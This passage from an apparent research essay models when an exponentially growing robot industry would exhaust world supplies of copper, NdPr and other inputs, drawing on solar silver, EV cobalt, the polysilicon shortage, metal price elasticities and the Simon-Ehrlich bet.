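time to saturation = doubling time × log₂(headroom) ÷ (1 + log₂(1 − L))

If L is 0.2, material use per robot falls by 20 percent each time yearly robot production doubles, so each doubling raises demand for the material by 60 percent. Demand that would have reached world output after ten doublings then takes nearly fifteen. Demand stops growing only if L reaches 0.5. Learning rates are normally measured per doubling of all units ever made, but when growth is steady, that total doubles as often as yearly production does.

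The table applies each formula to the invented material with room for ten doublings.

| Change in intensity | Robots double every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Halves once | 2.8 years | 5.5 years | 11 years | 22 years |
| Falls 5 percent a year | 2.5 years | 5.2 years | 10.8 years | 23.5 years |
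| Falls 20 percent a year | 2.7 years | 6.0 years | 14.7 years | 56 years |
| Falls 20 percent with each doubling | 3.7 years | 7.4 years | 14.7 years | 29.5 years |

The last two rows match only when production doubles once a year. If production doubles every 3 months, a 20 percent yearly fall in material use per robot delays saturation by less than 3 months, while a 20 percent fall with each doubling delays it by 14 months. If production doubles every 24 months, the yearly fall delays saturation by 36 years, and the fall with each doubling delays it by less than 10 years.

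### Magnets and joints in robots

Using a model, SMM forecasts that China's output of industrial robots will rise 15 percent in 2026 but the total weight of magnets in them will rise only 9 percent, so magnet use per robot would fall by about 5.2 percent. The reason is that robot makers now compete more on cost than on performance and worry about volatile rare-earth prices, so they are improving motor designs and control software and trying other materials. SMM's figures are slightly inconsistent, since it gives an average of 20 kg of magnet per robot but its totals imply 22.2 kg in 2025 and 21.1 kg in 2026.

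Even if the forecast is right, it could mean a saving of 5.2 percent a year or a saving of 23 percent each time output doubles. The two are equal at 15 percent growth, when output doubles every five years, but they are very different for a faster-growing sector. The table applies both rates to the NdPr limit for humanoids with 3.25 kg of magnets.

| Magnet use per robot | Robots double every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
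|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.1 years | 6.3 years | 12.5 years | 25.1 years |
| Falls 5.2 percent a year | 3.2 years | 6.5 years | 13.6 years | 29.7 years |
| Falls 23 percent with each doubling | 5.1 years | 10.2 years | 20.3 years | 40.7 years |

The last row isn't believable. By the time robots used up the supply, manufacturers would be building 21 billion a year with only about 15 grams of magnet in each, while SMM estimates that a robotic vacuum cleaner contains 55 grams. Savings from experience must stop at some physical minimum. The magnet substitutes considered earlier saved at most three doublings, and only if ferrite worked in most of the body.

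Robots may also gain joints. Adamas Intelligence finds that the average humanoid developed so far has about 36 driven joints, and expects the number to rise towards the 78 it counts in a human body. If magnet use rose in proportion, saturation would come 1.1 doublings earlier, and a saving of 5.2 percent a year would take more than 14 years to offset the increase. Magnet use would probably rise less than that, because many of the new joints would be in the hands, where motors are small. If each new joint needed a tenth as much magnet as an existing one, magnet use would rise by only 12 percent, bringing saturation forward by a sixth of a doubling. The number of motor controllers would still more than double.

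Memory per robot is also rising, so robots will not need less of everything. The ninefold increase from Tesla's previous chip to AI5 brings saturation forward by 3.2 doublings.

### Silver in solar cells

The solar industry has been reducing the silver in each cell for much longer. Manufacturers print fine lines of silver paste on each cell to carry its current. Chou reports in *From Volatility to Value* that the average amount of silver per watt has fallen by more than 90 percent since 2010, or roughly 15 percent a year. Manufacturers have printed finer lines, removed the wider silver strips that used to collect the current, and begun to use silver-coated copper powder. According to Oxford Economics' *Silver, the Next Generation Metal* (2025), the coated powder cuts silver use by 30 to 50 percent and lowers a cell's efficiency by less than 1 percent.

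Total use still rose for most of the past decade. The table combines figures from the Silver Institute's *World Silver Survey 2025* (2025) with later ones from the institute's *Silver Market in a Deficit for Fifth Straight Year* (2026) and pv magazine's *Silver demand from PV industry expected to drop 19% this year* (2026).

| Year | Silver used in solar cells, million ounces | Share of world silver demand |
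|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 81.6 | 8.2 percent |
| 2019 | 74.9 | 7.4 percent |
| 2022 | 118.1 | 9.2 percent |
| 2023 | 192.7 | 16.1 percent |
| 2024 | 197.6 | 17.0 percent |
| 2025 | 186.6 | 16.5 percent |
| 2026 (forecast) | 151 | 13.6 percent |

For a while, savings in silver per watt kept up with the solar industry's growth. *Hubbert's theory and photovoltaics* (2017) notes that the industry used about 75 million ounces of silver in both 2011 and 2016, although the capacity it added each year had roughly tripled. Then in 2023 silver use jumped 63 percent. Ziv and Bazilian (2024), in *Solar Surge Puts Pressure on Silver Supply*, report that installations rose 64 percent that year, so silver per watt hardly fell.

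A likely reason is that manufacturers were switching to TOPCon cells, which are more efficient and have silver contacts on both sides. SolarQuarter's *The Silver Learning Curve for Photovoltaics and Projected Silver Demand* (2023) reports that TOPCon cells then needed 20 to 26 milligrams per watt, 30 to 80 percent more than the older type. In pv magazine's *The richest silver mine isn't underground but in solar*, recycling researcher Pablo Dias describes silver use per watt as declining, rising suddenly when a new cell design arrives, and then declining again. Robot designs are changing faster than solar cell designs, so similar jumps in material use per robot seem likely.

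*The silver learning curve for photovoltaics and projected silver demand* (Hallam, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found a longer-term learning rate of 20.3 percent, at which each doubling of production raises total silver use by 59 percent. The paper concluded that the industry needed a rate above 30 percent to allow for future growth.

Prices, as well as experience, seem to affect how much silver solar panels use. According to ACAP, an Australian solar research centre, manufacturers shipped 703 GW of panels in 2024 and used 8,600 tonnes of silver. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026), an article on the industry's technology roadmap, gives 706 GW and 7,244 tonnes for 2025. Silver use per watt therefore fell 16 percent. Cumulative shipments rose by a little over a third of a doubling, from which Hallam and colleagues' learning rate predicts a fall of only 8 percent.

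The Silver Institute's figures show that silver use in solar cells fell by only 6 percent in 2025, so that year alone is not conclusive. But the forecast for 2026 is a further 19 percent fall, in a year when installations should level off, according to *Solar silver thrifting not enough to curb demand*. Manufacturing experience would account for about a third of that fall. The average silver price rose 42 percent in 2025, and silver went from about 8 percent of the cost of a solar cell to more than 20 percent, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to cut their use of it faster.

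### Cobalt in car batteries

Cobalt per kilowatt-hour has fallen even faster. Adamas Intelligence's *Cobalt use in EV batteries continues to shrink* (2025) reports that the electric cars and hybrids sold from January to August 2025 contained 38.8 thousand tonnes of cobalt, 4 percent more than a year earlier, while their total battery capacity rose 28 percent. Cobalt per kilowatt-hour therefore fell 19 percent, from about 74 grams to 60.

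Much of the saving came from lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) puts their share of new electric-vehicle batteries at over 55 percent in 2025, up from nearly 50 percent in 2024. That increase alone would cut average cobalt use by about 10 percent. The rest of the saving presumably came from batteries that use more nickel and less cobalt.

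The saving is much smaller when measured by battery factories' purchases. The Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026) finds that production of cobalt-containing batteries for all uses rose 32 percent in 2025 and the cobalt in them rose 22 percent, so cobalt per kilowatt-hour fell only 8 percent. This figure leaves out the switch to cobalt-free batteries, which also differed between sales and production. Cobalt-containing types fell by 8 percentage points to 44 percent of the battery capacity in electric vehicles sold, but rose by 2 points to 48 percent of what factories made for vehicles. Factories were making more batteries than carmakers were selling in cars. Sales are probably the better guide to the trend, but factory purchases determine how much cobalt the industry takes from the market in a given year.

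### Did total demand still rise?

The table compares the savings with the growth in output. The 2014–2024 figures, from Oxford Economics, are approximate because they compare the stock of installed panels with the yearly flow of silver.

| Case | Output | Material per unit | Total use | Saving per doubling of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar silver, 2011–2016 | Tripled | Down 67 percent | Unchanged | 50 percent |
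| Solar silver, 2014–2024 | Up more than tenfold | Down about 70 percent | Tripled | About 30 percent |
| Solar silver, 2022–2023 | Up 64 percent | Almost unchanged | Up 63 percent | Almost none |
| Solar silver, 2024–2025 (roadmap) | Almost unchanged | Down 16 percent | Down 16 percent | Not meaningful |
| Cobalt in cars sold, 2024–2025 | Up 28 percent | Down 19 percent | Up 4 percent | 44 percent |
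| Cobalt in cobalt-containing batteries, 2024–2025 | Up 32 percent | Down 8 percent | Up 22 percent | 18 percent |
| Magnets in industrial robots, 2025–2026 (forecast) | Up 15 percent | Down 5 percent | Up 9 percent | 23 percent |

Total use rose in five of the seven cases, stayed the same in one, and fell only in the one where output had almost stopped growing. The saving per doubling also varies too much to use one learning rate for robots.

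None of these industries grew as fast as a robot sector that doubled every year. The fastest growth in the table, 64 percent in solar in 2023, equals doubling every 17 months, and it came with almost no material saving. This is weak evidence that rapid growth prevents savings, because it covers only one year, when the industry was also changing its cell design. But the table also provides no good evidence that savings speed up to match very rapid growth. For doubling times of a year or less, it seems safer to count specific redesigns as one-off savings than to assume that a past percentage saving will continue.

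### Why savings might arrive too late

Robot makers would have little reason to save materials until late in the boom. At mid-2026 prices, a humanoid contains about $120 of copper and $130 of NdPr, each less than half a percent of the cost of even the cheapest robot's parts. By comparison, silver was already about 8 percent of the cost of a solar cell before its price surged. The price of copper or NdPr would have to rise roughly twentyfold to reach that share. A firm that couldn't get magnets at any price would redesign its motors sooner, but by then the shortage would already have begun.

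Industries respond to high silver prices in different ways. Newman (2025), in *Silver Supply & Demand*, expects the solar industry's cuts in silver use to last. Makers of ethylene oxide, a chemical whose production requires a silver catalyst, mostly postponed replacing their catalysts, which will reduce demand only temporarily. Makers of AI hardware hardly responded at all. Robot makers in a race to expand might behave more like the AI industry.

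Manufacturers can be slow to respond when a material's price rises, as they were with cobalt. After the Democratic Republic of the Congo banned exports in February 2025, the price of cobalt hydroxide, the form the country mainly exports, more than quadrupled within the year. Factories making electric-vehicle batteries still used 25 percent more cobalt in 2025 than in 2024. In its *Monthly BRM market update*, Fastmarkets expects carmakers to move to low-cobalt batteries if prices stay high, which would affect demand in the medium term.

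A working design can also take years to reach production. pv magazine's *Solar cells built on dots and dashes of silver* (2024) describes a TOPCon design, published in July 2024, that needs only 2 milligrams of silver per watt. Fraunhofer ISE's *Silver Consumption in TOPCon Solar Cells Reduced by Factor 10* reports pilot cells with 1.1 milligrams per watt. Yet the average TOPCon cell made in 2025 had about 10, and the industry roadmap forecasts 6.3 in ten years. Dias points out that manufacturers have to show that they can make a new design reliably and on a large scale, and investors have to trust it.

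The time available to reduce material use depends on how fast production doubles. If robot makers begin a redesign when they use a tenth of world supply, they have 3.3 doublings left, which is 10 months if production doubles every 3 months, 3.3 years if it doubles every 12, and 6.6 years if it doubles every 24. Chou reports that silver use in TOPCon solar cells fell from more than 25 milligrams per watt in 2019 to 9 at the end of 2024. If a saving in robots also took five years, it would arrive in time only in the 24-month case.

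### What AI engineers could speed up

The best reply is that a robot sector could have vast numbers of AI engineers, while these industries had only human ones. Forethought expects AI to automate research and design before robots multiply. AI engineers could then foresee the shortage and prepare low-copper or magnet-free designs years ahead, while robots still used a tiny share of supply. Fast growth would also help new designs spread. If production doubles every three months, about fifteen sixteenths of factory capacity is less than a year old, so firms could build new factories for the new design instead of converting old ones.

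This is a good reason to expect shorter delays than in solar or batteries, but testing would still take time. A motor has to survive heat, shocks and millions of movements, and simulation can replace only some of the trials. Forethought acknowledges that a lack of physical infrastructure for experiments could hold back some kinds of technical progress until the industrial explosion has begun. New factories also take time to reach their planned output. The IEA finds that most battery plants can take more than five years from opening to get close to it, although AI might shorten that too.

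If AI made the TOPCon saving ten times faster, it would take six months instead of five years and would arrive in time even if robot production doubled every three months. But cutting material use by almost two thirds lets production double only 1.5 more times before saturation. That delays saturation by about four and a half months if production doubles every three months, compared with almost three years if it doubles every 24 months.

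Continuous improvement would help more, though not by much in the fastest case. Forethought guesses that robot technology now doubles in efficiency every one to four years. Suppose all that progress went into saving one scarce material, and the amount in each robot halved every year. If robot production doubled every three months, a material whose use could double ten times before reaching world output would last 3.3 years instead of 2.5. If production doubled only once a year, total use would stay level for as long as the halving continued, and robots would not use up the supply. But after ten years each robot would contain about a thousandth of the original amount, which is hardly possible for the copper in a motor.

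## What happens as robots approach the whole of world supply

Nearly every tonne of copper and magnet metal the world produces already has a buyer. In an open market, robot makers could use all of it only by outbidding everyone else. Prices would therefore rise well before the saturation date, giving miners and refiners a reason to expand.

### What it costs to outbid everyone else

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. *Industrialization and the demand for mineral commodities* (Stuermer, 2013) estimates that in the long run it is about 0.4 for copper, 0.7 to 0.9 for aluminium, 0.2 for lead and close to zero for zinc, based on records from twelve industrial countries between 1840 and 2010. The calculations below use copper's 0.4 for rare earths as well, which is a guess.

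If supply is fixed, the elasticity is ε and robot makers want a share s of the supply, the price has to rise by this factor:

price multiple = (1 − s)^(−1/ε)

To free half of the world's copper, the price has to rise 0.5^(−2.5) times, or about 5.7 times.

| Share of supply freed | Elasticity 0.2 (lead) | 0.4 (copper) | 0.8 (aluminium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
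| 25 percent | 4.2 times | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 50 percent | 32 times | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 75 percent | 1,024 times | 32 times | 5.7 times |
| 90 percent | 100,000 times | 316 times | 18 times |

In this formula, no price is high enough to free the last tonne, so robot makers would approach the saturation output without reaching it.

These multiples are very uncertain. The statistical margin of error on copper's elasticity alone means that the price multiple needed to free half of supply could range from 3.3 to 24. Buyers also respond slowly. Stuermer found that copper demand closes only about 13 percent of the gap to its new level each year, so half of the response takes about five years. If robot makers needed half of the copper within five years, the price might have to rise thirtyfold. But the estimates come from much smaller price changes. At extreme prices many buyers would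 switch to aluminium, so the largest multiples in the table are probably too high.

Robot makers could afford large price rises. A humanoid contains about $130 worth of NdPr oxide at the mid-2026 price of about $120 per kilogram. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, assumes that a robot replaces workers who earn $50,000 a year and works five times as many hours as one of them. It would then earn about $250,000 a year, or $685 a day. The table compares these earnings with the extra cost of materials at an elasticity of 0.4. The copper column counts 83 kg per robot, including the copper in power supply, data centres and factories, which now costs about $1,100.

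| Share of supply freed | Extra cost of NdPr per robot | Extra cost of copper per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | $140 (5 hours of earnings) | $1,200 (2 days) |
| 50 percent | $600 (1 day) | $5,200 (8 days) |
| 75 percent | $4,000 (6 days) | $34,000 (7 weeks) |
| 90 percent | $41,000 (2 months) | $350,000 (17 months) |

Freeing half of the world's NdPr from other uses would add only 2 percent to the price of a $30,000 robot. Even freeing 90 percent would be worthwhile if the robot's earnings held up for a year or two. But earnings per robot would probably fall as robots multiplied. If a robot earned a tenth as much, freeing 90 percent of the NdPr would cost about 20 months of its earnings, and freeing 90 percent of the copper would cost 14 years of them.

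Governments might stop the highest bidder from buying everything, though. They could reserve copper for power grids or restrict exports, as China did with rare earths in 2025.

Higher prices would also attract new supply. At 5.7 times the mid-2026 price, the world's yearly output of refined copper would be worth about $2.1 trillion instead of $370 billion.

### When solar makers overtook chipmakers

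Polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon, is the raw material for both computer chips and most solar cells. Until the mid-1990s its makers produced it only for the chip industry, and the small solar industry used the scrap. Solar makers' share of demand rose from 10 percent in 1995 to 90 percent in 2014, according to the market analyst Bernreuter (*Polysilicon Uses*, 2020).

A 1999 study for the European Commission predicted the solar industry's silicon shortage, which it expected towards 2005. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Market Analysis* explains why the industry did little about it. Polysilicon makers had already built too many plants for the chip industry once, and wanted commitments from solar firms before building more. Solar firms could buy silicon cheaply on the spot market, so they saw no reason to pay in advance.

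In 2004 Germany raised its payments for solar electricity, and demand jumped. Sun & Wind Energy (2005) reported that solar makers' use of silicon had grown from 2,300 tonnes in 1998 to 10,600 in 2004, a doubling every 2.7 years, and that expanding a plant took about 18 months.

| Year | Used by solar makers | Used by chipmakers | Solar share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1,500 tonnes | 13,600 tonnes | 10 percent |
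| 2004 | 10,600 tonnes | about 20,000 tonnes (forecast for 2005) | about 35 percent |
| 2007 | 30,000 tonnes | 18,900 tonnes | 61 percent |
| 2014 | 250,000 tonnes | 28,000 tonnes | 90 percent |

The 2007 figures come from a Prometheus Institute report, as described in an article on Asensio's website. Solar makers first used more than half of the world's polysilicon in 2006, according to an assessment that Shana reported.

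Polysilicon cost an average of $24 per kilogram in 2003. By 2006, solar makers were paying $50 to $80 under long-term contracts and sometimes as much as $330 on the spot market (Sun & Wind Energy, *Full steam ahead*, 2006). The spot price peaked at $475 in April 2008 (Bernreuter, *Déjà vu on the polysilicon market*, 2024). Contract prices rose less, to a little over $200 that year (pv magazine, *What's next for polysilicon?*). Yu, Song and Bao (2012), in *Why did the price of solar PV Si feedstock fluctuate so wildly*, attribute the swings mainly to sudden changes in demand for silicon, rather than to production costs, exchange rates or the wider economy.

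Solar makers became the largest buyers without taking much silicon away from chipmakers, who used almost as much in 2007 as they had been expected to use in 2005. The solar industry grew by using new output, scrap and stocks that chip firms resold at a profit. The shortage hurt solar makers most. It stopped a roughly 40-year fall in solar panel prices, according to The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008). Chipmakers could more easily pay the higher price because silicon is a small part of the cost of a chip but was a large part of the cost of a solar cell.

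Supply therefore goes to the buyers who can earn the most from each kilogram, and they aren't always the fastest-growing ones. Robot makers would be in the chipmakers' position in the markets for copper and NdPr, because the two metals now cost only about $1,200 per robot, even counting the copper in power supplies, data centres and factories. They might do worse in the market for memory, where AI data centres can also pay very high prices.

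The supply response was large but slow. A new polysilicon plant can easily take three years to design, build and bring to full output. Solar firms began signing contracts of up to ten years, and the American solar company SunPower helped finance a South Korean plant by paying in advance. The number of plants rose from 11 in 2004 to 61 in 2010. The two largest producers used the established process for most of their expansion because newer processes ran late. The Japanese firm Tokuyama, for example, postponed a 200-tonne plant of a new design from the end of 2005 to early 2007. Solar makers also used thinner wafers. During 2004 the German firm Deutsche Solar cut the thickness of most of its wafers from 330 to 270 micrometres.

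The spot price had fallen to $55 by 2010 and, according to CleanTechnica's *Polysilicon Solar Cheapest Over Next 2 Years, Say Analysts* (2011), was below $30 by November 2011. More than 40 plants closed between late 2010 and early 2013. A similar cycle followed a smaller price peak in 2022. Chinese firms expanded so much that 400,000 tonnes of unsold polysilicon had piled up by the end of 2024, according to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Industry Is Risking New Shortage*.

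World polysilicon output grew about ninefold between 2004 and 2014, doubling about every three years. That is much faster than copper output has grown, and it was possible because silicon comes from quartz, which is abundant, so the industry was short of plants rather than ore. The case is therefore a better guide to making reducers and refining rare earths than to mining copper. Even so, the polysilicon shortage lasted about five years. At its earlier pace, the solar industry grew less than fourfold in five years, whereas a robot sector that doubled every year would grow 32-fold.

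### Growth after saturation

Suppose that robot makers did obtain the whole world supply of NdPr, and that neither the supply nor the amount in each robot changed. Production would stop growing at about 95 million robots a year. The number in use would keep rising until as many robots wore out each year as manufacturers built. If each robot lasts ten years, that number is:

saturation output × robot lifetime = 95 million × 10 = 950 million robots

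| | Robots double every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in use at saturation | 34 million | 69 million | 137 million | 266 million |
| Further growth before levelling off | 28-fold | 14-fold | 7-fold | 3.6-fold |

In all four cases the number of robots in use levels off ten years after saturation. If production had been doubling every year, that number would grow by 69 percent in the first year after saturation, by 18 percent in the fifth and not at all after the tenth. Exponential growth would therefore end at saturation, but most of the increase in the number of robots would come afterwards.

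If each robot worked around the clock and did the work of about four people, 950 million robots could do the work of nearly 4 billion people. But today's output of reducers, about 500,000 sets a year, would support only 5 million robots, so the size of the robot population depends greatly on which inputs manufacturers manage to expand.

Errors in estimates of material per robot also matter more after saturation. If each robot needs twice as much NdPr as estimated, saturation comes only one doubling earlier, but the final number of robots is half as large. An error in the estimated robot lifetime hardly affects the date of saturation but changes the final number proportionally.

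If NdPr supply kept growing at the forecast 6 percent a year, about 1.3 billion robots would be in use ten years after saturation. Their number would then also grow by 6 percent a year, doubling about every 12 years.

Recycling makes almost no difference while production is doubling every year, but it would become important once the first large generations of robots wore out. If recyclers recovered 80 percent of the NdPr in old robots, manufacturers could build about 171 million robots a year in the second decade after saturation and 232 million in the third. Production would eventually approach 475 million a year, five times what newly mined and refined metal alone would allow.

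Other kinds of machines could also keep multiplying if they didn't need the scarce input. For example, a limit on NdPr would give manufacturers a strong reason to build factory arms with ferrite magnets.

### Is there enough ore?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think material shortages are unlikely to set a low ceiling on industrial growth. Combined with Binder's work on mining costs, the argument goes roughly as follows:

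1. Solar farms covering 2 percent of the area of the oceans could raise the world's energy use a hundredfold. They would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper.
2. Reserves and other known or estimated deposits contain only 6.6 billion tonnes, but the continental crust contains at least 132 trillion.
3. In the past, mining technology has improved enough to keep metals affordable as the best ores ran out.
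4. Poorer ores take more machinery to mine, but metal mining is such a small part of the economy that this hardly slows growth.
5. Growth can therefore continue for many doublings before a lack of metal stops it.

The calculation about the crust in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains two mistakes, and correcting them strengthens the argument. The crust's mass is about 22 quintillion tonnes, not 2.2 quintillion, so it contains about 1.3 quadrillion tonnes of copper. MacAskill and Moorhouse also write that miners would have to make 15 percent of their estimated 132 trillion tonnes of copper available, but 20 billion tonnes is only 0.015 percent of that estimate.

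More seriously, most of this copper may be impractical to extract. In ores with more than about 0.1 percent copper, the metal forms separate mineral grains that a mill can sort from the rock. Below that concentration, geologists think, most copper atoms are locked inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and freeing them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The crust averages only about 0.006 percent copper. Geologists haven't settled whether there is such a sharp barrier, but the total amount of copper in the crust is poor evidence of how much robots could use.

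There is strong historical evidence that resource extraction can grow enormously without raising most prices. *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth* (Schwerhoff and Stuermer 2015, revised 2019) covers 65 resources from 1700 to 2018. Yearly extraction rose more than 6,000-fold, while most prices, after inflation, showed no upward trend. The paper's explanation is that poorer deposits contain much more metal in total, so each improvement in mining technology opens up a larger quantity. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 20 percent 5,000 years ago to less than 1 percent today. However, a 6,000-fold rise over three centuries is only one doubling every 25 years, and a robot sector might give miners just one year to develop the technology for each doubling.

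Binder estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings of the economy. This would lower the growth rate only from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year, which lengthens the doubling time by about a week. Binder thinks even this is an overestimate, because manufacturers could switch to other materials. He expects the depletion of oil and gas to be a larger problem. But the calculation assumes that mining is already the right size and grows as fast as the rest of the economy. It covers how much equipment the mines would need but not how soon enough of them could open.

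The argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that a lack of ore would end an industrial explosion after only a few doublings. But it has almost no bearing on the saturation date, which depends on yearly output. If geologists found ten times as much copper in the crust tomorrow, smelters would still produce about the same amount next year.

### Could robots build the mines?

Robots could build mines and refineries as well as more robots. High prices would make this very profitable, and if supply started to double as fast as robot production, robots would never take up all of world supply.

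Whether they could do this in time depends on how long a mine takes to open. Copper mines now take about 17 years from discovery to production, but robots working day and night on deposits already explored might be much faster. If they could open a rare-earth mine and refinery in three years, they would have to start at least three years before NdPr saturation. The table shows how far the robot sector would have grown by then, and how much robot demand would have raised the price at an elasticity of 0.4.

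| Three years before saturation | Robots double every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots' share of NdPr supply | 0.02 percent | 1.6 percent | 12.5 percent | 35 percent |
| Price rise caused by robots | Almost none | 4 percent | 40 percent | Threefold |
| Robots in use | 8,000 | 1 million | 17 million | 94 million |

The reply is convincing if production doubles every year or more slowly. Millions of robots would be available to build the mines, and the price would already have risen enough to attract investors. If production doubled every three months, almost no robots would be available, and investors would have to act on forecasts alone because the price would not yet reflect a shortage.

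AI systems might make such forecasts very reliable, but solar firms also had good forecasts and still didn't want to pay for new polysilicon plants while silicon was cheap. Mining would also have to expand enormously. If each mine takes three years to open, builders would need seven times as much capacity under construction as was already running to keep supply doubling every year. To double it every three months, they would need more than 4,000 times as much.

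### *The Limits to Growth* and a bet on metal prices

If robots did build mines that fast, the amount of ore in the ground would start to matter. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that exponential growth in demand would exhaust important resources within decades. Its exponential index is the number of years that reserves would last if consumption kept growing at a constant rate:

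exponential index = ln(1 + g × s) ÷ g

Here g is the continuous growth rate, and s is the number of years the reserves would last at present consumption. The table applies the formula to copper, with mine output of 23 million tonnes a year.

| Copper included | Output stays constant | Output grows 3 percent a year | Output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves (0.98 billion tonnes) | 43 years | 27 years | 4.9 years |
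| All known and estimated deposits (6.6 billion tonnes) | 286 years | 75 years | 7.6 years |
| Continental crust (1.5 quadrillion tonnes) | 66 million years | 483 years | 25 years |

Schwerhoff and Stuermer similarly calculated that reserves would last 26 years and the supply in the crust 483 years, which they consider effectively infinite. That is reasonable at 3 percent growth, but if copper output doubled every year, miners would use up today's reserves in about five years and every known or estimated deposit in less than eight. So even if yearly output stopped limiting robot production, the amount of ore would limit it within a decade, unless robots could extract copper from much poorer rock or do without it.

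A well-known weakness of the index is that reserves aren't fixed. They include only ore that firms can mine profitably with current technology. Estimates of copper reserves rose from about 0.8 billion tonnes in 2018 to 0.98 billion in 2024, although miners extracted more than 20 million tonnes a year over that period. Saturation dates have a similar weakness, because they treat yearly output as fixed. But output responds to higher prices more slowly than reserves do, because a price rise can make known ore worth mining immediately, but someone has to build a mine before output grows.

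The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would keep resources from becoming economically scarce. In 1980 he challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich to a bet. As Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov recount in *Photons = Tokens* (2026), Ehrlich and some colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the total price after inflation was higher in September 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower, they would pay him. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

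The result depended on the dates. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the bet had run from 1980 to 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. Similarly, someone who bet in 2003 that the price of polysilicon would rise would have won easily in 2008, but by late 2011 the price after inflation was roughly back to where it had started.

Litowitz and colleagues suspect that the AI build-out could finally produce the scarcity that the Club of Rome predicted, because a copper mine takes two decades to develop and a new generation of AI chips takes two years. Simon's argument relies on prices having enough time to change what people build. Ten years was enough for metals whose consumption was growing by a few percent a year, but in that time a robot sector that doubled annually would increase its demand about a thousandfold.
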